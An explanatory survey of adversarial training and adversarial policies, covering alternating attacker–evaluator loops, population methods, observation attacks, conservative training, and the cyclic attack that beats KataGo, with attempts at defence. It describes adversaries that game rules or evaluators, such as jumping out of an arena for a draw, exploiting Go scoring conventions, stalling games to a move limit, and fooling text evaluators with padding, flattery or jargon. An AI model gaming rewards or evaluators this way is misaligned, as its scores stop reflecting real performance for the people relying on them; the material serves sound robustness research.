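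After a million moves of training on checkers and 7×7 Go, these agents won 14.9% more games than conventionally trained ones with one learning algorithm and 15.9% more with another. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the positions themselves, because these agents also had a second network for the low-value positions and, on each move, followed whichever network gave the higher value. The conventionally trained agents had only one network. All the test games also began from the normal starting position, so they measured general strength and not resistance to an attacker.

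Guo and colleagues varied the adversarial share of the retraining data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, in four robot games and the strategy game StarCraft II. They retrained a policy that plays the game, so its errors showed up as lost games. A higher share generally made the policy stronger against the adversary and weaker against normal opponents, and no single share was best in every game. In two of the games, a penalty shoot-out and a race past a blocker, a share of 10% already helped.

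In a wrestling game between four-legged robots, changing the share made no difference. The adversary had learned to jump out of the arena, because a robot that falls out without touching its opponent gets a draw. Retraining the other robot could not fix this flaw in the rules.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of adversarial training inputs can be too high, using simulated robots whose sensor readings an adversary alters. One version of the method failed on a four-legged robot when all its training inputs were adversarial, because the agent became too pessimistic. A half-and-half mixture generally worked. The strength of the attack also matters. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overly aggressive attack can make the task unsolvable, so that the agent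 has nothing to learn from, while a weak one produces little robustness.

Keeping old attacks in the training data guards against forgetting, but it shrinks each round's share of the data. If half the data is adversarial and comes equally from ten rounds, each round supplies 5% of the total. A developer can give more weight to the old attacks that still fool the evaluator, but this requires retesting all of them after every round.

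Developers also choose how long each side trains before the other takes its turn. Each side can make a single update per turn, which takes little compute, but the evaluator may then never face a fully trained attacker. Guo and colleagues instead trained each side until its performance levelled off. A developer can end the evaluator's turn when its error stops falling on a held-back set of the attacker's finds, or when its error on ordinary data starts to rise. Because the held-back finds come from the same attacker, they are weak evidence of how the evaluator will do against the next one. A better test for ending the whole loop is to train a new attacker on a fixed budget and count the confirmed errors it finds. Researchers ran nine rounds of this alternating training in Go.

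### Cycling and forgetting

The natural stopping point for the loop is a Nash equilibrium, where neither the generator nor the evaluator can gain by changing its strategy alone. Training the two in turn may not reach this point, and even if it does, the evaluator may still make many errors.

Suppose an attacker has three tricks for fooling an evaluator of text: padding, flattery and jargon. The evaluator is a small network, and retraining it on one trick fixes that fault but makes it easier to fool with the others. The table gives invented success rates for each trick.

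| Trick | Evaluator retrained on padding | Evaluator retrained on flattery | Evaluator retrained on jargon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Padding | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Flattery | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Jargon | 50% | 100% | 0% |

After the evaluator is retrained on padding, the attacker switches to flattery and succeeds every time. Retraining on flattery cuts the success rate to zero, but a new attacker then succeeds every time with jargon. Once the developer retrains on jargon, the evaluator is again fully vulnerable to padding, as it was before the first of the three rounds. In each round the success rate of the latest attack falls from 100% to 0%, so a developer who tested only against that attack would call every round a success.

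No pair of fixed choices is stable here, because whichever side commits second can beat the other. The attacker can always reach 100% success if the evaluator has to commit to one version first, and the evaluator can hold it to 0% if the attacker commits to one trick first. Randomising removes the advantage of moving second. If the evaluator picks one of its three versions at random for each input, every trick succeeds half the time, and an attacker that picks its trick at random succeeds half the time against every version. These random strategies form the equilibrium, and strict alternation between fixed choices cycles around it forever.

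Smaller steps don't necessarily cure this. Take the simplest continuous case, in which the evaluator controls a number $x$, the attacker controls $y$, and the loss is $xy$. If both follow their gradients at once with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x-\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta x$$

and $x^2+y^2$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ each time. The only equilibrium is at $(0,0)$, and the two players spiral away from it. With $\eta=0.1$, they are about 1.6 times as far away after 100 steps. A smaller $\eta$ slows the spiral without reversing it.

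The table assumes that the evaluator forgets. A real network forgets an old defence because nothing in its new training data reinforces it. Suppose a larger network, trained on all three tricks together, would let each through only 20% of the time. Strict alternation never produces this network, because each retraining set contains only one trick. Ordinary retraining can produce it if the generator's earlier finds stay in the training mixture.

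### Training against a population

A more systematic remedy is to keep past opponents as well as what they found. The double oracle algorithm, from *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* by McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), stores every strategy that either side has used and computes the equilibrium mixture among them. Each side then looks for the best reply to the other's mixture and adds it to the stored strategies. The algorithm stops when neither side can find a reply that does better than its current mixture.

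The example begins with the padding attacker and the evaluator retrained on padding. The attacker adds flattery, and the developer responds by adding the version retrained on flattery. The evaluator's best mixture then uses the padding version a third of the time and the flattery version two thirds, so padding and flattery each succeed 33% of the time. Jargon succeeds 83% of the time against this mixture, so the attacker adds it. Rebalancing the two existing versions lowers the attacker's success rate only to 67%, so the developer adds the version retrained on jargon. With all three tricks and all three versions in the store, the best mixture is a third of each, and no reply improves on 50%.

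So a fresh attacker succeeds half the time, rather than every time as it did after alternation. To lower that rate, the developer needs a better evaluator. If the larger network that lets each trick through 20% of the time is available, the algorithm adds it because it is the best reply to an even mixture of tricks, and the attacker's success rate falls to 20%.

When the strategies are neural networks, there are too many to list. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which replace the exact best reply with a network trained by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the current mixture. PSRO estimates the table of results by playing the stored strategies against one another. Ten strategies on each side require 100 pairings, and adding one to each side requires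 21 more. The stopping rule also becomes less reliable, because a training run that is too short can miss a better reply that exists.

A mixture also doesn't help much when its members share a weakness. Guo and colleagues trained an adversary against a penalty taker that switched at random between two well-trained policies between games. The adversary still reached a win rate of about 80%.

### Learning the attacker's habits

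A generator may find a thousand examples that are all slight variations of one trick, and retraining the evaluator on them corrects only one error. To find more kinds of error, a developer can reward the generator for variety and train several generators from different random starting points.

The evaluator can also learn to penalise the generator's style instead of the flaw. If every generated answer in the training data has a low label, the evaluator can reduce its loss by recognising the style, which may be much easier than recognising the flaw. It will then underrate good answers in that style and still overrate answers with the same flaw in another style. A developer can counter this by also keeping the generated answers that turned out to be good, with their high labels, so that the evaluator has to use something other than style to separate good answers from bad ones.

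Guo and colleagues showed how narrow a learned defence can be by testing two attacks on the same StarCraft agent. The older attack trained the adversary only to increase its own reward, while their stronger attack also trained it to reduce the agent's. After retraining against the older attack, the agent avoided defeat in 87% of games against that adversary but in only 4% against the stronger one. When retrained against the stronger attack instead, the agent avoided defeat in 89% of games against that adversary and in 99% against the older one. Some of this may be specific to StarCraft, where the gap between the attacks was largest. In the race past a blocker, the agent retrained against the older attack still withstood the stronger one 86% of the time.

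### Adversaries that alter an agent's observations

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) was an influential early test of the alternating loop in robot control. The trained adversary changes what an agent observes but not the world itself, as a faulty sensor would. If the true state is $s$, the agent chooses its action from an observation $\hat s$, which may differ from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$ in any coordinate. The agent's policy takes the evaluator's place, and its loss is the reward it fails to earn. The simulator tracks the true state and returns the true reward, so no labelling is necessary.

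Finding the most damaging adversary for a frozen agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary receives $-r$ whenever the agent receives $r$. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, this attack cut an agent's score from its usual 5,687 to −872 by making it walk the wrong way. The strongest earlier attack had only reduced the score to 268.

Some of this weakness is unrelated to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent an exactly optimal policy in a small grid world, and an adversary could still repeatedly send it into a trap by shifting its apparent position one square. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of two bridges over a valley. The short, narrow bridge is better in clear weather and the long, wide one is better in fog, so an agent that expects fog needs a different plan as well as better perception.

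For the defence, Zhang and colleagues alternated single updates of the agent and the adversary. They gave the agent a memory of past observations, since a single observation is no longer reliable, and added a smoothness penalty for large changes in action after small changes in input. The table compares the combination of all three measures with ordinary training. The attack columns give the lowest average reward across six kinds of attack, including hundreds of adversaries aimed at the finished agent.

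| Simulated robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Full defence, no attack | Full defence, worst attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 3,291 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 3,842 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 5,359 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Alternation alone does not explain all of the improvement. On Ant, it raised the worst-case reward only to 33, and to 716 with memory, whereas the smoothness penalty without any learned adversary reached 2,511. The attacker's strength during training also mattered. On Hopper, an older form of adversarial training with a weaker, gradient-based attacker ended with a worst-case reward of 291, below the 636 of an agent with no defence.

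Later researchers found that this defence helps but is incomplete. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) warns that an agent trained this way may adapt to the type of attacker it meets. The paper instead used a more efficient adversary in the same loop, which made the agents generally more robust.

Nakanishi and colleagues trained their own versions of these agents and tested them against newer attackers, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of 2021. On HalfCheetah, alternating training with the smoothness penalty had a worst-case score of 3,504, against 2,839 for the penalty alone. On Ant, the penalty alone scored higher, with 3,196 against 2,408 for alternation. Alternation also needed twice as many simulation steps, 20 million instead of 10 million on Ant, because each side must gather its own experience.

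Their own method doesn't require separate training for the adversary. It uses the agent's own value estimates with the sign flipped, as the white-box football adversaries of Casper and colleagues do, and from these it finds the false observation that would do the most harm. On HalfCheetah this gave a worst case of 4,647 after a million steps, whereas alternation had used 10 million. However, the defended agent performed much worse when there was no attack, earning 6,027 compared with 10,985 for an undefended agent with the same basic learning algorithm.

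Plain alternation does worse than theory suggests. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that this is because the two sides must learn at well-matched speeds, which makes the equilibrium hard to reach, but they did not test this explanation separately.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust learning methods and two standard ones under 44 kinds and degrees of disturbance. The 2021 method, which combines alternating training with memory and a smoothness penalty, ranked first against altered observations and also against altered actions, which it was not designed to handle. Its score fell below half its normal level when several disturbances hit at once, such as changed physics together with delays. The adversary used in its training alters only observations, so the agent gets no practice with delayed motor commands.

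### Attackers that generate hostile configurations

An attacker can also build the situation that the defender has to handle. *Learning an Adversarial World Model for Automated Curriculum Generation in MARL* (Hill, 2025) describes a game on a grid of 10 lanes by 30 squares, with four cooperating defenders at one end. The attacker creates enemy units at the other end and chooses each unit's lane, health, speed, damage and other attributes. It can't control the units after that; they advance and attack whatever is in range. Stronger units require disproportionately more energy, so the attacker can't always create the strongest one. The attacker wins if any defender dies or a unit gets through.

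The attacker and defenders trained together for 500 games. By the end, the attacker placed units on both flanks at almost the same time in 94% of games, compared with 10% for random play. It sent one unit directly behind another in 98% of games, compared with 7% for random play. The defenders spread over different lanes in 93% of games and gathered in one lane in 81%, both of which happened in under 1% of random games.

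These habits were rare when the opponent didn't learn. Defenders trained against a random attacker spread out in only 13% of games, and an attacker trained against random defenders used the flanks in 14%. This supports the claim that each side developed its tactics in response to the other's. It doesn't show which defenders were better, because Hill tested each group against its own opponent, never both against the same attacker.

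The defenders' survival time rose over training but fluctuated. Hill attributes the dips to new tactics by the attacker, which the defenders then learned to counter. The same curve could come from partial cycling, with old tactics returning once the defenders had forgotten how to counter them. Testing the latest defenders against saved copies of earlier attackers would distinguish the two explanations. The evidence comes from one training run on a laptop, with no test against a fresh attacker. The attacker also relied on two formations in nearly every game, so it is unclear how varied its attacks were.

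### Conservative training without new labels

Every method so far needs a label or a simulator that supplies the true result. Neither may be available when the only data are records of past laboratory experiments and testing a new design takes months. Conservative training needs no new labels. It lowers the evaluator's score for whatever an optimiser finds, on the assumption that an unusually high score for an input far from the data is probably a mistake.

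Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) apply this to design problems in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Each recorded design $s$ has a measured value $y$. During training, an optimiser starts from recorded designs and follows the evaluator's gradient uphill for a fixed number of steps. Writing $\mu$ for the distribution of designs it ends up with, the loss is

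$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim D}\big[(V(s)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[V(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}[V(s)]\Big)$$

The first term fits the evaluator to the measurements. The second lowers the scores of the optimiser's designs and raises those of recorded ones, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. If the second term didn't raise the scores of recorded designs, the evaluator could reduce the loss by lowering every score.

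A simplified case shows how large the correction is. Suppose the evaluator can set each score independently, and let $d(s)$ and $\mu(s)$ be the frequencies with which $s$ appears in the data and among the optimiser's proposals. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$V(s)=y(s)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(s)}{d(s)}-1\right)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a design that the optimiser proposes ten times as often as it occurs in the data loses 0.9 points. One that appears equally often in both keeps its score, and one that the optimiser never proposes gains 0.1. If a design is absent from the data, no measurement stops its score from falling. In a real network, the design's similarity to recorded designs limits how far its score falls, and the optimiser moves to other designs once the score is low enough.

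Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same idea for agents that must learn from recorded behaviour. The evaluator $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that cannot try its actions out never discovers that an attractive one was overrated. A common form of the loss is

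$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D(\cdot\mid s)}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-T)^2\big]$$

where $T$ is the usual training target, the reward received plus the predicted value of what follows. The logarithm is close to the highest score among all the actions, so minimising it pushes down mainly the action that currently looks best. The recorded actions get a matching push upwards. No separate generator is necessary, because the formula covers every action at once.

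Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough $\alpha$, the evaluator does not overestimate the value of the policy that trains on it. In their experiments, the resulting agents often earned two to five times as much reward as agents trained with earlier methods for learning from recorded data, especially when the data came from a complex mixture of behaviours. Trabucco and colleagues' version outperformed several existing methods on tasks that included designing protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials.

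The drawback is that unfamiliar inputs lose points even when they are good. In the formula above, the deduction depends on how often the optimiser proposes a design relative to how often it occurs in the data, not on the design's quality. If the best protein is unlike any in the records, a strongly conservative evaluator will steer the search away from it, and because nobody will then make and measure that protein, the mistake will go unnoticed. Lowering $\alpha$ gives such a design a better chance but also lets more overrated ones through, and without new labels the developer has little evidence for telling them apart.

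## Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

A Go program is harder to fool than a bare evaluator, because a search checks the network's judgement before every move. KataGo's search uses the network's policy and value outputs to build a tree of possible continuations, and each visit adds one position to it. To choose that position, the program walks down the tree from the current board. At each position $x$ on the way it follows the move $c$ with the highest

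$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value, for the player to move, of the positions examined so far after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move, $S$ is the number of positions in that part of the tree, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy but have been examined little. When the visits run out, the program normally plays the move it has examined most.

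So the search may take a long time to first visit a move with a very low policy probability. In a tree of 50 positions, the second term is $0.14\alpha$ for a move with a probability of 50% and 24 visits, but only $0.007\alpha$ for an unvisited move with a probability of 0.1%. This is how KataGo missed the kill at E1 in the example from Lan and colleagues.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo network of the time played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than about 128 search visits. These estimates are rough because they rest on a chain of comparisons between programs, but the attacks below also worked when KataGo used far more than 128 visits.

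### Two meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues attacked single positions without training a generator. Their program searches recorded games for positions in which one or two added stones mislead the target. An average game yields about 600,000 altered positions, far too many to check one by one with an examiner that uses 800 visits.

To shrink the search, they add stones only inside areas that already belong to one player, where an extra move normally wastes a turn. They also work backwards from the end of the game. A stone that gains something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, when more of the board was open, so once the examiner finds that a stone matters, the program can skip it in earlier positions.

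The largest saving comes from an inequality. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the target's win rate for the altered position $s'$ is wrong by at least 0.5, and the examiner's win rates for $s'$ and the original $s$ differ by at most 0.1. Then every successful attack must satisfy

$$|V(s')-V_{\text{ex}}(s)|\ \ge\ 0.5-0.1=0.4$$

The examiner has already scored $s$, so this test needs only the target's score for $s'$. It eliminates more than 99% of the candidates without running the examiner on them. The whole procedure was usually over 100 times faster than checking every candidate.

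Showing that the program's reply is wrong is harder. The examiner is also KataGo, so the added stones might mislead it too. Lan and colleagues therefore have it evaluate the best move from the original position as well, and they keep the higher of the two resulting win rates. They also require that, if the target chose move A before the change and move B after it, the examiner rates A as good and B as a blunder on both the original and the changed board. A person checking the result then only has to see that A is more important than B.

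The 58% success rate against KataGo at 50 visits, with two added stones, comes from only 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, 11 of which were successes. The paper's abstract gives it as the rate at which KataGo chose losing moves, but in the detailed results it is the rate at which KataGo badly misjudged the win rate. The rate for losing moves was 68%, or 13 games, and it fell to 21% with one added stone. A game counts as a success if the attack works on any position in it, so these rates don't show how often KataGo errs on a randomly altered position.

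Three amateur players then checked 100 randomly chosen examples from all the experiments. After thinking briefly, they agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and after longer discussion they agreed on the rest. They recognised every losing move as a mistake when the target was a network without search, but only 70% when the target used search, because a program that looks ahead avoids the most obvious blunders.

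Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues found that the network relies heavily on the last move, so the history matters. They acknowledge that they had no way to steer a real game into the positions they found.

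### Training an adversary on whole games

Wang and colleagues' adversary starts from an empty board and can only place stones or pass, so KataGo's own moves help create every position in which KataGo goes wrong. They trained the adversary by victim-play, in games against KataGo, and left KataGo's moves out of the training data because learning from them would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo. They allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position but not to read its weights.

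The adversary has its own tree search and its own network, which starts with random weights and needs about 2% as much computation per position as KataGo's. An ordinary Go program uses its own policy to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense in training, where the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary and KataGo have very different styles, so the adversary's search draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy and uses the ordinary selection rule for the adversary's own moves.

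This treats KataGo as if it played without search, so it underestimates KataGo when it does search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of these points. That version predicts the replies better, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, which makes it impractical against a strong opponent. They trained with the version that models KataGo without search.

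An adversary starting from random weights would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. Once it was beating the strongest network playing without search, Wang and colleagues increased the opponent's visits from 1 to 2, then 4, and so on up to 131,072. From 2 visits on, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase. The curriculum had 28 stages.

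The first adversary they trained exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules in use scored the board as it stood. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. KataGo's network without search lost 99.9% of its games this way. In a sample of 250 games, it estimated its win probability at above 99.5% after its last move in every game, but lost 247 of them.

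Wang and colleagues published this attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022). Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo had actually won those games, since Go is not normally decided by counting dead stones. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo was trained and configured for the rules they used. KataGo's value estimate was wrong under those rules, but the attack depends on a scoring convention and reveals little about how well KataGo judges a fight. The attack also stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits.

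They therefore barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which had to win on the board. Its training took 2,223 days of computing on one V100, a graphics processor for data centres, or about 14% of what KataGo's own training had used. The adversary trained on only a million games, to KataGo's 57 million, but the later games needed a lot of computing because KataGo searched so long on each move. The table shows the results against KataGo when it was again allowed to pass early. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

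| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues note that Timbers and colleagues concurrently used a similar method to win 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits, though that opponent may not have been superhuman.

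The adversary that beats KataGo is itself weak at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, according to the team's web page *Human games*. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. In both tests its search wrongly assumed that its human opponents would reply as KataGo does, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much. KataGo beats professionals, so an adversary that loses to a novice must be beating it by exploiting a specific weakness.

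### The cyclic attack on the board

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Players must therefore keep judging which groups are safe and which need another move.

The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, summarises the attack in three stages. The adversary forms a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones. By this point, KataGo's stones form a closed ring with the adversary's stones inside and outside it. If the adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties, it captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

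A Go expert on the team analysed one such game, with KataGo playing Black at 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated win rate was above 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that any player would normally call dead. KataGo enclosed it in a ring of stones and took control of the centre. From move 74 the adversary slowly built a wall around the ring. For more than 100 moves KataGo did nothing effective about it, though even a player with a few months' experience might have found a move that saved the ring. On move 189 the adversary blocked the ring's last escape.

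KataGo's value network typically gives KataGo a win probability above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate then falls sharply, often just one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. In 25 sampled games against an earlier version of the adversary, the last chance to avoid defeat came on average 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured. The adversary's network had trained on such games, and its estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

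The search misses the capture because it evaluates the end of each line with the same value network, so it detects the danger only in lines that reach the capture or come very close to it. More visits help by allowing longer lines. The expert picked ten lost games and had KataGo choose a move again at the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight.

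But the adversary had also trained against opponents with more visits, and it learned to set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves before it happened. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each one with a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

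After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was already beating the strongest network when that network played without search. It did this by luring the network into building a large group with few liberties. The group was often not a ring, and the method almost never worked when the network used 4,096 visits. The adversary settled on rings at around 270 million steps, but it still struggled against opponents that used search. Only at nearly 500 million steps did its traps become deep enough to beat them.

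### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero (8 of 132) and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo (5 of 142). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

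Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and did much better with it, playing without any help from a computer. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Pelrine won a game against KataGo and another against Leela Zero, both at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available there. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

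Pelrine won even after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat virtually any opponent. Other people have since used the attack against FineArt, Sai and other programs. Because people can learn the attack from game records, the weakness can't depend on an exact sequence of moves or an exact pattern of stones. An attacker could develop such an attack on a program with public weights, then use it on one with secret weights.

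The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* cites the wins as evidence for its title. The dispute is partly about what "superhuman" means. Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman because it plays ordinary games far better than any person, and the attack doesn't change that. The post uses a stricter standard, that no human should be able to beat the program. The method is still hard to carry out, and the post warns readers that they probably couldn't do it themselves, since Pelrine is an unusually skilled amateur. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker has to build the trap and also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

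The weakness is also hard to remove. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports cyclic attacks that still beat later versions of KataGo, although its developer had added such positions to its training.

### Proposed causes

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information from all along the group, and in Wu's account this information travels from stone to stone as it passes through the layers. On a ring, the information can return to its starting point, and the network can't detect this. It then counts the same liberties again and evaluates the ring as much safer than it is.

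Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself matters. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, one with a closed ring and the other with a gap in it. The difference didn't affect the best move or the safety of any group, and it changed the score by at most a point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Wang and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that a few of the 256 channels in layer 26 (each a grid of numbers covering the board) changed across the whole board when the ring was opened. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on ring positions. They showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions. This is good evidence that the closed ring triggers the misjudgement, but much weaker evidence for double counting.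 Wang and colleagues caution that the fault may begin in an earlier layer.

Wu's explanation seems to best fit convolutional networks such as KataGo's, because information in them spreads mainly between neighbouring points. But the team later trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, this program was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause.

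Closed rings are also rare in normal games, which probably contributes to the weakness. KataGo learned from games against itself, in which neither side had a reason to build them. Self-play may fail to correct the weakness because both sides share the same network. A player that wrongly believes a ring is safe won't try to capture it, so the mistake may go unpunished and stay out of the training data. The proofs that self-play converges to a strategy no opponent can exploit apply to idealised versions of it.

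Becoming stronger may even have made KataGo easier to trap. As the adversary trained against stronger networks, its win rate against an early, weak one fell. Wang and colleagues studied the games and doubt that the early network was any better at detecting the danger. When far ahead, it tended to make unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the large group. The stronger networks more often played elsewhere to gain points.

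## Attempts to make Go programs robust

Stronger ordinary play didn't protect KataGo, so developers have to train it against the cyclic attack specifically. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences: adding hand-written positions to the training data, alternating attack and defence for nine rounds, and using a different kind of neural network. A newly trained attacker beat all three, usually by capturing a ring of stones again.

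Go should be one of the easier domains for building robust programs. Go programs play ordinary games far better than any human, while image classifiers and language models struggle to surpass people even on ordinary inputs. An attacker can only make legal moves. Because Go is adversarial, resisting a hostile opponent is part of playing well, so in principle developers need not give up strength for robustness. Defenders also had a clear first target in the cyclic attack, which people can understand and easily teach a novice to stop.

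### Three definitions of robustness

No program plays Go perfectly, so "never loses" would be too strict a standard. Tseng and colleagues use three others.

A program is human-robust if it makes no game-losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. To test this, suppose an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's moves to a human. The program fails if the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The observer chooses the moves because the human would otherwise have to predict where the program goes wrong. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky habits, such as a beginner's needless captures that happen to block an attack.

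Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computing that produces a successful adversary. For a program $\pi$ and a required win rate $q$, it is

$$C_q(\pi)=\min_T\big\{\operatorname{compute}(T)\;:\;\Pr(\pi_T \text{ beats } \pi)\ge q\big\}$$

where $T$ ranges over training methods and $\pi_T$ is the adversary that a method produces. The adversary may use no more computing per move than its target. Dividing by the target's own training cost gives a relative figure. At a win rate of 50% this can't exceed 1, because repeating the target's training produces an equal player, which wins half the time. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack sets an upper limit on $C_q$, while a failed one sets no lower limit.

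The third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program gets more thinking time, measured in visits. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues let each program play a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. If the program needs a larger increase in visits to overcome the adversary than its copy, its search is poor at correcting the flaw.

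### Training on hand-written positions

David Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, soon after the cyclic attack became known. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides from there, and training on the outcome corrects the network if it misjudged the ring. When Go players online found other ring positions that fooled the program, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

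This was enough to stop the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that, without any search, the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 rematch games (94.1%). But when Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary against that network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

By December 2023, KataGo had received about 3.3 times as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues trained the improved adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100), regularly replacing its opponent with the latest KataGo network. The adversary then won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied the shape more. They suspect that the defence had left fewer exploitable positions, which pushed the adversary towards a narrower attack.

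In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to the training data. The same adversary won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, again starting from the 2023 one. After 293 GPU-days it won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It used a larger, oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training, because games against a deeply searching opponent take a lot of compute.

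Those 293 GPU-days are about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The share is 9% if all the training that went into the 2023 adversary is counted too. The larger figure is fairer for an attacker starting from nothing, but someone who already has an old adversary needs only the compute for the update.

The oblong ring attack also worked against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against that network won fewer. KataGo therefore probably had this weakness before the February additions, which covered the attacks already known but not this one.

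### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that don't use rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network.

At first the new adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached a limit of 900 moves. The software then scored the unfinished board, which could put the adversary ahead in games it would have lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues began counting such games as losses, which reduced their frequency from 59% to 22%. Penalizing them more heavily than any ordinary loss reduced it to zero.

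The adversary, trained with 6% of the compute used to train the network, eventually found a real weakness and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

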